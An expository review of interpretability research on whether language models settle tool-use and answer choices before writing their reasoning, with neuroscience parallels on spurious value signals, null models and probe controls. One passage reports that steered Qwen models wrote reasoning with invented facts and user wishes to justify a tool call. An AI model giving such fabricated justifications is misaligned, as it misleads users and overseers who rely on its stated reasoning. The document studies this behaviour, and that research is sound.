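A kernel describes how a sequence of letters maps onto an answer, but different mechanisms can produce the same kernel. One system might keep a running total but lose 10 per cent of it at each step, so that a letter ten places before the end counts only 0.35 times as much as the last one. A second system might forget nothing but give each letter 0.9 times the weight of the next, which produces the same kernel. In the accumulation model, each unit of evidence at time t contributes w(t)e^(−(T−t)/τ) to the total at time T. The kernel measures only this product, so it cannot separate the weight on incoming evidence, w(t), from the leak, set by τ.

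A flat kernel is ambiguous too. A system that picks one of the 40 letters at random on each trial and answers with it would produce a flat kernel, because every position has the same influence over many trials, even though the system never combines two letters. Its low accuracy would distinguish it from a system that does combine them, since it would be right on only 22 trials in 40, or 55 per cent. Researchers therefore have to interpret a kernel's shape together with the system's accuracy.

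Like a prediction error, a running total may be unnecessary for a language model, because every letter is still in its prompt. The model could keep a count as the letters come in, or count them all at the end. Xue and colleagues favour counting at the end as the explanation for answers that follow reasoning. In the examples they inspected, the model went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, and attention from the final position went partly to those counts. Attention to the original letters remained concentrated on the first and last ones, even though all the letters now influenced the answer about equally.

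This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers selected the examples for illustration, and attention to a written count does not prove that the answer depends on it. The models might also have formed a count while reading and used it only after reasoning. Xue and colleagues propose training a probe at each turn to look for a running count, and changing the written counts to see whether the answer changes too. A running count is possible in principle, since a study they cite found one in a deployed language model, which tracks the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it.

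### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

A model that writes out its reasoning may reach its choice through that reasoning, or may have made the choice before it started writing. To find out which, researchers record the hidden state at successive positions, from the last token of the prompt to the last token of the reasoning, and train a separate probe at each position to predict the model's final choice.

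*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applied this method to questions with two possible answers, probing at the colon after "Let's think step by step". The probe's direction was the average hidden state before a final "yes" minus the average before a final "no". The researchers randomised which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting the option letter. In a summary of the results, Jo's *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that the probe's AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks and that steering reversed the answer in more than half of cases.

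*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines models' decisions about whether to use a tool. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The two main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. One benchmark, When2Call, mixes requests that need a tool with others where the model should answer directly, ask a follow-up question or decline. The researchers built a second benchmark from two parts of BFCL, a public test of tool use. The available tool fits the request in only one of the parts.

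Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probe could predict whether it would call a tool. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

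Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the probed token varies more once the reasoning starts. Every prompt ends with the same token, but the token 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning could be almost any word. The hidden state there also reflects that word, which makes a probe harder to train even if the model's inclination has not changed.

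### Pushing the model towards a tool

To test for a causal role, the researchers computed the average hidden state before a tool call minus the average before no tool call, and steered with this direction. They used 100 new examples for each test. The table gives the percentage of actions that changed at the greatest strength, when the models reasoned before acting:

| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
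|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered the model with a vector of similar length that separates true from false statements in an unrelated logic task. No action changed, so steering with a vector of that length does not by itself disrupt tool use.

The written reasoning often changed to support the action that steering favoured. When a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model at first wrote that it could not play music. Under steering, it wrote that the user wanted the song, the volume tool was available, and the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such changes. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had led Qwen to call a tool on When2Call, and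 in 53 of these the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or wishes that justified the call.

The steering results show that the direction influences tool use, but they do not show when the model makes the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from the hidden state before the reasoning, but they added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so it was still acting when the model reasoned and chose its action. In Qwen, the same steering strength changed 26 to 62 per cent of actions with reasoning but only 18 to 29 per cent without it, which fits the idea that steering during the reasoning contributed to the effect. If the choice were already fixed before the reasoning, it is not obvious why reasoning would make it easier to change.

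A cleaner test would steer the model only once, at the last token of the prompt, and not during its reasoning. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models this way to change which tool they named. Across eight models, steering once produced the intended tool name in 56 to 78 per cent of 210 pairs of tools, while random directions of the same length did so in at most three pairs. However, these models named a tool immediately, so the effect did not have to last through any reasoning.

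*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examined an internal feature that promotes the token that opens a tool call. The researchers took 200 pairs of prompts, one requiring analysis and the other execution, and copied the feature's activation from the execution prompt to the analysis prompt. The model then called a tool in 37.0 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for a control feature. The feature clearly helps to start the call, but it acts as the model writes, and the decision to call a tool could have been made earlier, before the reasoning.

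### A decision or an easy question

Like Gilg and colleagues' preference probes, the early signal may reflect the content of the request rather than the model's own choice. If someone asks for the weather in Paris and the prompt offers a weather tool, almost anyone could predict the tool call from the text.

The benchmarks make this a serious concern. In the BFCL test, requests with a suitable tool came from one collection and requests without one came from another. If the model usually acts correctly, a probe can predict its actions by detecting which collection a request came from. In When2Call, some prompts offer no tools, and a probe can easily detect an empty tool list. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with a probe given only the prompt's text.

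Wu and colleagues made this comparison for the choice between tools. They predicted which tool a request needed by finding the tool whose average hidden state was closest to the request's hidden state. A separate sentence encoder, given only the request, did about as well. To separate the model's own choice from the meaning of the request, they then shuffled the list of tools in the prompt, which sometimes changed the model's answer. A predictor given only the request and the set of tools cannot distinguish the two orders. The final hidden state of Gemma 3 4B matched the answer for its own order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times, so it carried information about the model's choice. The score was 76 to 76 for Qwen 3 4B and 92 to 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama result did not pass the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

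The April result has not been tested this way, and tool choices that vary with the order of a list would be a good first test. Another approach is to separate what a question requires from what the model does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model needs a tool for a question and another to predict whether it calls one. The call could be decoded at most layers and positions, most clearly in late layers and near the end of the prompt. The most informative cases are those in which the model needs a tool but does not call one, or calls one it does not need, because a probe that detects only the need will mispredict the call.

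Whether a choice can be read early also depends on the task. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles that required following a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. The model solved 98.7 per cent of them with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt, before that reasoning began, identified the final answer only 17.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Whether a tool fits a request is usually plain from the prompt, so the high scores for tool use may not carry over to choices that take several steps.

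### A leaning that can still change

Even if the early signal reflects the model's state rather than the request, it may be only a leaning. The first and last readings agree in just over 80 per cent of examples, so they differ in almost one in five. Some of these differences may be probe errors, since a leaning at the start is harder to read than an action that is about to happen. In other examples, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

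Jo describes a small example in which a model's leaning may have changed. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 answers, although the car has to be at the car wash. Jo used a second language model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to read Qwen3-8B's inclination just before it gave its recommendation. In five of the six answers examined that went on to recommend driving, the reading was still "walk". Reasoning may have overturned a default at the last moment. But the hidden state should already favour driving by that point, so the second model may have misread it. The second model's success also depended heavily on wording. It identified "walk" in 2 of 16 control cases when asked an open question, and in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between the two words.

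In a larger study from June 2026, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer at once, and recorded its answer and confidence. This basic measurement did not use probes. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For example, if confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first four sentences, the boundary is at the third sentence.

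Because every sequence has a largest rise, that rise is evidence of a sudden decision only if it is much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the largest rise on a set of mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the problems, the boundary fell 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma model and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through in gpt-oss-20b. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured, with an average confidence of 0.69, one or more answers that it later dropped. A probe trained at that stage could have detected a strong preference for an answer other than the final one.

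After the boundary, the reasoning seemed to matter much less. The researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems and then made the model answer. The table shows how often it kept its original answer:

| Numbers altered | Before or at the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 61% | 95% |
| 50 per cent | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier part, they removed everything after it, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they altered the later part, they left the earlier part intact. Changing half of the later numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the text after the boundary had some influence. The sentence at the boundary may also be the first to state the result, in which case altering it changes the answer directly.

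The April and June results seem to conflict, since the April study places the choice before the reasoning and the June study places it well inside. Case selection could explain much of the difference. Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every case in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removed the cases in which an early choice was most likely, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues kept easy requests. Scalena and colleagues also did not test tool use, so nobody has yet located the boundary for the decisions in the April study. Cutting off the reasoning at each sentence and making the model act would show how often its first inclination persists.

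### Defining commitment before looking for it

A probe learns to predict what the model eventually does, and it may succeed even if the model does not yet prefer that action. Suppose that a request will reliably lead the reasoning to a tool call. A probe can learn to recognise such requests, although the model would answer directly if it had to act at once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this problem by defining commitment from the model's own probabilities before they train any probe. For a question with two possible answers, they compute

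δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

at each token, where P is the probability that the model would continue with a given form of the answer. The model commits at the first token at which three conditions hold. The answer with the higher probability is the one that the model eventually gives, δ is at least 2 in size (about 88 per cent against 12), and the lead does not change hands before the answer appears.

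For example, suppose that δ is 0.5, 2.5, −0.3, 1.0, 2.2 and 3.1 at six successive tokens, and the model writes "yes" at the seventh. The second value is large enough, but the third favors "no" and the fourth is too small. The model therefore commits at the fifth token, two tokens before the answer.

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, filling in a fixed five-line form that ends with the verdict. On average, the model's answer was settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. The measure of when the answer is settled tracks the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. In one version, the model settled early on the wrong answer in eight cases.

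The template explains part of this lead. In the main version, the model states whether the sum is even or odd on the line before the verdict, so once it has written "even", the verdict must be "yes". The lead is measured up to the word "yes", so the average of 17 tokens in that version includes some tokens written after the text already contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the lead depends on the template, and it was shorter in a stricter replication.

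The definition also has limits for detecting a decision as it happens. Its last condition depends on the rest of the answer, so researchers can apply it only in retrospect. A probe trained to predict δ also worked much less well when the task was reworded. Its predictions correlated with the true values at about 0.95 when it was tested on the prompt format used in training, but at only about 0.4 when it was trained on other formats and tested on a reworded prompt. Steering along the probe directions at the greatest strength moved δ by an average of 0.12, compared with a typical margin of 2.58, and did not change any final answers.

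The April study did not measure commitment in this sense. To do so, researchers could end the model's reasoning before it starts and compare the probability that the model opens a tool call with the probability that it begins an ordinary reply. If the tool call is already much more likely, and remains so when they repeat the measurement after each sentence of reasoning, the model was committed before it reasoned. If the tool call becomes much more likely only later, the probe had predicted the outcome of the reasoning.

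A strong reading at the end of the reasoning can also reflect the next word rather than a settled choice. In the puzzles of Han and colleagues, the model often mentioned a wrong candidate before it reached the right one. Just before such a mention, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6 per cent of the time, but a matching probe for the final answer was right only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to chance. With another Qwen model, a different kind of probe and general-knowledge questions, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

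This objection barely applies to the earliest reading in the April study, because the model writes reasoning next, not a tool call. It does apply to the last reading, at the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to act. A nearly perfect score is expected at that point and does not show how long the choice had been settled.

### Choices that did not exist yet

Researchers sometimes try to determine when a model made a choice by asking it afterwards. The error in this method, which Shkolnikov (2026) calls "deferred commitment" in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, is to treat a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. The experiment used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each had to secretly choose one of ten numbered options, reply only "DONE", and later say which option it had chosen.

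The answers were spread over all ten options, although every run had exactly the same text up to the question. A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text so far, so all the runs were in the same state when the model wrote "DONE", and that state could not have held a 3 in one run and a 7 in another. The choice arose only when the model sampled its answer. When Shkolnikov instead put a secret choice into the prompt, the models later gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability, so they can evidently keep a choice that is in their context. Repeating the question almost never changed the answer when the prompt contained a choice, but it did when no choice existed, which could look like a change of mind.

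In the April study, Esakkiraja and colleagues avoid the simple form of this error because they read the hidden state before the reasoning and did not rely on what the model said later. But the same argument limits what they could have found, because the state at the end of the prompt is identical in every run with that prompt. If the model calls a tool in only some of those runs, the early state can contain a tendency that all the runs share, but not the decision for any one run. The high AUROC suggests that this tendency was strong for most prompts in these benchmarks and that chance had little effect on the decision.

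Researchers could test how well the word "decision" fits by running each prompt many times with ordinary sampling. If every run ends in a tool call, the outcome was fixed in advance, though perhaps only because the reasoning always reaches the same conclusion. When only about half of the runs end in a call, the early probe will be wrong about half of the time, because it must give the same reading in every run. Probes at later positions could then show where the runs diverge and whether a particular sentence of the reasoning changes the outcome.

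## When a signal that looks like value is something else

A probe that predicts a tool call may be detecting only the kind of request in the prompt. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with value, which here means expected reward except where noted. In 2018, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argued that the standard analysis identifies cells as encoding the value of an action even when none do. Later work showed that some methods used on artificial networks can fail in a similar way.

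### Cells that drift

The standard analysis, which regresses a neuron's spike count on the reconstructed values Q₁ and Q₂, identified 42 per cent of the simulated cells that followed one of these values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then ran it on simulated cells unrelated to the task.

In their simulated sessions, a learner chose between two actions over four blocks of trials. The chances of reward for the two actions were 10 and 50 per cent in one block, 90 and 50 in another, 50 and 90 in a third, and 50 and 10 in the last, in random order. A session took about 174 trials. The unrelated cells followed a random walk:

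f(t+1) = [f(t) + z(t)]₊

Here f is the firing rate, which starts at 2.5 spikes per second, and z is a small random step with a standard deviation of 0.1. The brackets again set negative values to zero. The researchers randomly paired each of 20,000 such cells with a session and counted it as an action-value cell if its spikes were significantly related to exactly one of the two values. With two tests at the 5 per cent level, a little under 10 per cent should pass by chance, but 42 per cent did, the same share as for the true value cells.

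The significance test is misleading because it wrongly assumes that trials are independent. Suppose that a cell's firing rate drifts upwards halfway through a session, just as the block begins in which action 1 pays 90 per cent of the time. The rate and Q₁ will then both be high for the next 40 trials or so, and the test counts this as 40 agreements, even though the rate rose only once. Learned values and drifting rates both change slowly, so a session of 174 trials may contain only a handful of independent comparisons. Doubling the number of blocks in a session did not reduce the share of false value cells, because the effect needed for significance shrinks as the number of trials grows.

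Recordings from real neurons also drift, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* identifies one cause unrelated to the brain's activity, the movement of recording probes within the tissue. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from two experiments that did not involve learning from reward and matched them with the simulated values. Their analysis classified 36 per cent of 89 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent of 39 neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as "action-value cells". These shares are within the range reported for the striatum.

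They propose two remedies. The first is a permutation test, which compares how well a neuron's activity matches the values from its own session and those from other sessions. A true value cell should match its own session best. In simulations, the test wrongly accepted drifting cells only at the rate expected by chance and still identified 29 per cent of the true value cells. They then applied it to 214 neurons that another group had recorded from rats' basal ganglia, the set of deep structures that includes the striatum. The standard regression classed 32 per cent as action-value cells, and the permutation test only 3.6 per cent. The permutation test does miss some true cells, but if it misses them at the same rate as in the simulations, a genuine 32 per cent should have fallen only to about 22.

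The second remedy is to replace long blocks of trials with a random mix of the four pairs of reward probabilities, each marked by its own colour. Once the animal has learned what the colours mean, the researcher regresses the spikes on the reward probabilities themselves. These jump from trial to trial, so a slow drift in firing cannot follow them. In simulations, this design correctly identified 59 per cent of true value cells and mislabelled 8.5 per cent of drifting cells as value cells, compared with the 9.5 per cent expected by chance.

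### Cells that follow the probability of choice

A cell can also be involved in the task and still not encode value. An animal may learn which action to take without learning what either action is worth. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores a single number, W, and uses these rules:

P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))
ΔW = α(2R − 1)(a − P)

R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if the learner took action 1 and 0 if it took action 2, and α is 0.17. At first W is 0 and P is 0.5. If the learner takes action 1 and gets a reward, W rises by 0.17 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.085, and P rises to 0.52. If it takes action 1 and gets no reward, W falls by the same amount and P drops to 0.48. The learner comes to prefer the better action in every block without ever computing a value for either action.

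The researchers added cells whose firing followed P to this learner, then analysed them in the usual way, as if they didn't know how the learner worked. They could still fit Q₁ and Q₂ to the learner's choices, and the analysis misclassified 38 per cent of the cells as action-value cells.

The mistake comes from the rule that a cell counts as a value cell if its activity is related to exactly one of the values. The probability of choosing action 1 rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂, so a cell that tracks this probability is related to both. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one of the two relationships reaches significance. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of doing so, half of these cells would pass exactly one test and be counted as value cells. Many researchers try to prevent this by adding the animal's choice to the regression, but in the simulation this hardly helped,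 and 36 per cent of the cells still passed.

A better test uses the sum and the difference of the two values. Because

Q₁ = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) + ½(Q₁ − Q₂)

a cell that follows Q₁ should be related to both the sum and the difference, while a cell that follows the probability of choice should be related only to the difference. This works only if Q₁ and Q₂ vary equally, since otherwise the sum and the difference are themselves correlated. With randomly mixed trials and both relationships required, 32 per cent of true value cells passed, against 5 per cent of cells that followed the probability of choice and 0.2 per cent of drifting cells.

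A cell whose activity followed Q₁ − 0.5Q₂ would still pass this test, and whether such a cell encodes the value of action 1 is partly a matter of definition. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that no analysis can rule out every alternative, and they advise researchers to state which ones they have in mind.

### The reply of 2021

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their earlier recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They measured how much the neurons' activity drifted, then simulated cells with the same amount of drift but no relation to action value. The standard regression classed just over 10 per cent of the simulated cells as action-value cells, about twice the 5 per cent expected by chance. It had misclassified the random walks simulated in 2018 at more than four times the chance rate. Realistic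 drift therefore creates false value cells, but in these data it created far fewer than the random walks did.

They then applied four stricter tests. One used the values from other sessions, as in the permutation test above. Another used pseudosessions, which are simulated sessions with the same block structure and a simulated learner. The other two left the behaviour unchanged and scrambled the neural record, preserving how strongly a cell fluctuates at slow and fast rates but shifting when the fluctuations occur. All four gave about 5 per cent false positives on the simulated cells.

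On the real recordings, three of the tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain area but one of the eight, the dorsolateral striatum. The test with values from other sessions found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. Shin and colleagues consider that test too strict for their experiment. Every session had similar blocks, and the better side always switched from one block to the next, so the values from another session often rose and fell with the real ones or moved opposite to them. A true action-value neuron would then match the values from the wrong session nearly as well as those from its own.

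The answer to the second objection is less decisive. Many neurons that tracked one action's value also tracked the sum or difference of the two actions' values, and few tracked a single value alone. Five of the eight rat brain areas represented the sum and difference more strongly than the individual values. Recordings from monkeys, in which the values varied randomly from trial to trial, showed a similar mixture. So drift does not explain away the value-related signals in these brains, but the evidence that they represent action values specifically is weaker.

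Later studies have used tests of this kind. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* compared each neuron's relation to value with its relation to the values in 200 pseudosessions. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* used 1,000 pseudosessions for decoding, and warns that a decoder can falsely detect a slow variable even when tested on held-out trials, because those trials come from the same session as the training trials and share the same drift.

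### Position in the prompt as a kind of drift

A language model's hidden states can reflect its position in the text, which advances steadily. This could imitate a value signal, as moving electrodes or fatigue could in animal recordings, although a model with fixed weights has neither. This possibility is an inference from the animal work, not a published criticism of any language-model study.

In the two-step game of Demircan and colleagues, a feature that simply faded as the prompt grew longer would correlate somewhat with a learner's prediction errors, which tend to be large in the first episodes and shrink as its estimates settle. The feature in layer 34 jumped when the payoffs or routes changed halfway through a game, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. In the grid task, Demircan and colleagues also compared Llama's features with the values of a learner trained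 on random rewards, and for the most part these matched less well than the true values. A more direct check would be to correlate the feature's activity in one game with the errors from other games. But if every game has the same payoffs, the errors will follow a similar course each time, and the check will be too strict for the reason that Shin and colleagues give. Changing the payoffs from game to game would solve this.

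The nearest published counterpart to a drift control is in a study of reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Researchers trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. The original probes did better than these in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

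Researchers can also confuse value with the probability of choice in language models, although applying this concern to them is again an inference. The coordinates in Gemma that Hayes and colleagues found to follow relative value may be one case. Adding the model's choice of slot machine to that regression might not separate the two, since the same step failed for the simulated cells. Researchers can instead add the exact log odds of each choice, which they can get from the model's output scores. In an animal, they have to estimate the probability of choice from behaviour.

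### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Using a type of analysis that was common at the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where activity was significantly related to the task. They had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 10,000 places and accepts any result that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising from noise, about ten will pass by chance.

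In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an early language model from Google, so that it had learned nothing. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between the principal components of each layer and whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the 5 per cent significance threshold. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would probably remove these findings. A probe on the same hidden states also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern produced by "wonderful" goes with good reviews.

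The paper separates four kinds of failure. The examples about value in this table are hypothetical:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or the random seed, or comes from running many tests | A researcher reports the best of 80 layers without correcting for the search |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the kind allowed fits poorly | A straight line describes a unit that responds only to very high values |
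| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Value and the probability of choice predict the same activity |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can predict value, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first of these, and comparison with a suitable null model with much of the last. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind will not remove it. It also affects ablation, since a network may have several redundant routes to the same behaviour. An example from neuroscience is the confusion between action value and the probability of choice. Researchers resolved it by finding a quantity, the sum of the two action values, for which the two explanations make different predictions.

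### Comparing a network with randomised copies

To guard against dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If T is the score, such as a probe's accuracy, and B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

Suppose a value probe on the trained network reaches a correlation of 0.60, and probes on 3 of 100 randomised copies do at least as well. Then p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the 5 per cent level, but only if the trained network's correlation is higher than that of every copy.

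They tried this on three tasks with 100 copies each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the randomised copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia, a small open model. The copies in this task kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer, and only the layers above were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model did clearly better than the copies.

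These results show that a probe on a trained network gets much of its score from the words themselves, and comparing the score only with guessing would miss this. They do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A null model with every weight randomised tests whether training matters at all, while one that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the rest tests whether the layers add anything to the individual words.

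Sparse autoencoders need the same check, and Méloux and colleagues cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) in support. For the two-step game, a researcher could feed the transcripts of Llama's games to a randomised Llama and search its features for prediction errors. Every prediction error depends partly on the latest payoff, which appears in the prompt, so even a random network might yield a moderate correlation. Comparing the correlation of 0.58 with the random network's result would be more informative than comparing it with zero.

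Outperforming a random network is weak evidence for a claim about value. A trained model represents topics better than a random one, so a probe that only detected the topic would also do better on the trained model. The text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used as a baseline is a stricter comparison because it is also a trained network.

### Control tasks

A randomised network tests what the hidden states contribute to a probe's score. The probe may also contribute too much of its own. With enough weights and training examples, it can memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on the task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the hidden states of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever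 it appeared. "Cat" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. Nothing about grammar helps with such labels, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

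All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 units does almost as well on arbitrary labels, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

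Other researchers have criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best possible model for it would only memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity was misleading. One method scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, but the researchers' other experiments pointed the opposite way. They trace the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, when hidden states that record exactly which word is present also make the control task easier. The control task remains in use, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents it as a baseline for probes.

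Researchers usually test a value probe on tasks or questions it has not seen, so memorising single items is seldom the main danger. The probe may still learn one value for each kind of task. Leaving a whole topic out of training, as Gilg and colleagues did, guards against this more directly than random labels would.

### Information that a network carries but does not need

A probe that passes all these comparisons can still detect information that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on examples in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with these examples. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.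 Accuracy was 82.9 per cent for a network of the same design trained on the same number of examples with mixed tenses.

Much of this information came with the word embeddings, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When the researchers trained similar networks from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. That is still above chance, so the networks carried some information that their task did not require.

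The same may be true of a language model's distinction between good and bad. This distinction helps the model predict text whether or not it affects the model's choices.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's hidden states and measuring how much its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it.

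The opposite mistake is also possible, because a probe's direction may steer a model only weakly even when the model uses the information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probe directions with the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false statements. The cosine between a probe's direction and this difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and for the same side effects the researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe's direction. If only the part of a push along the difference affects behaviour, then with a cosine of 0.35 and a push 1.4 times as hard, the expected effect is 0.35 × 1.4, or about half that of pushing along the difference itself. This might partly explain why Gilg and colleagues could read Qwen's preferences so well but barely change its choices, though nobody has shown that it does.

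### From 95 per cent to 65

Some errors come from the way researchers arrange their data, and one study documents its own in unusual detail. Kirin investigated whether the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, reveal which of two replies a person preferred. Value here is human preference, not the model's own. The first version of the paper reported that a small trained evaluator picked the preferred reply 95.2 per cent of the time. The third version, from November 2026, puts the figure at 64.7 per cent and corrects two others:

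| Method | First version | Third version | Control missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% | Score both orders |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | Keep each pair on one side of the split |
| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | Keep each pair on one side of the split |

The evaluator reads two replies and gives a score, which is positive when it favours the first. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. It learned to favour the first reply, and did so in 75.8 per cent of pairs. When the preferred reply came second, its accuracy was 19.2 per cent.

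If s(c, r) is the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) the score with the rejected reply first, the two effects can be separated:

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]
order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 1.7, so the content part is −0.4 and the order part is 1.3. The original test would count this pair as correct because 0.9 is positive, even though the content part slightly favours the rejected reply. Counting a pair as correct only when its content part is positive gives the 64.7 per cent.

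The first version checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, and the scores for the two orders had a correlation of −0.94. This check missed the evaluator's bias because the bias added a constant to every score, which doesn't change a correlation. The bias also made accuracy seem to peak after the second round of training and then collapse, which Kirin had attributed to the training schedule. When both orders are scored, accuracy rises gently from 63.7 to 65.3 per cent.

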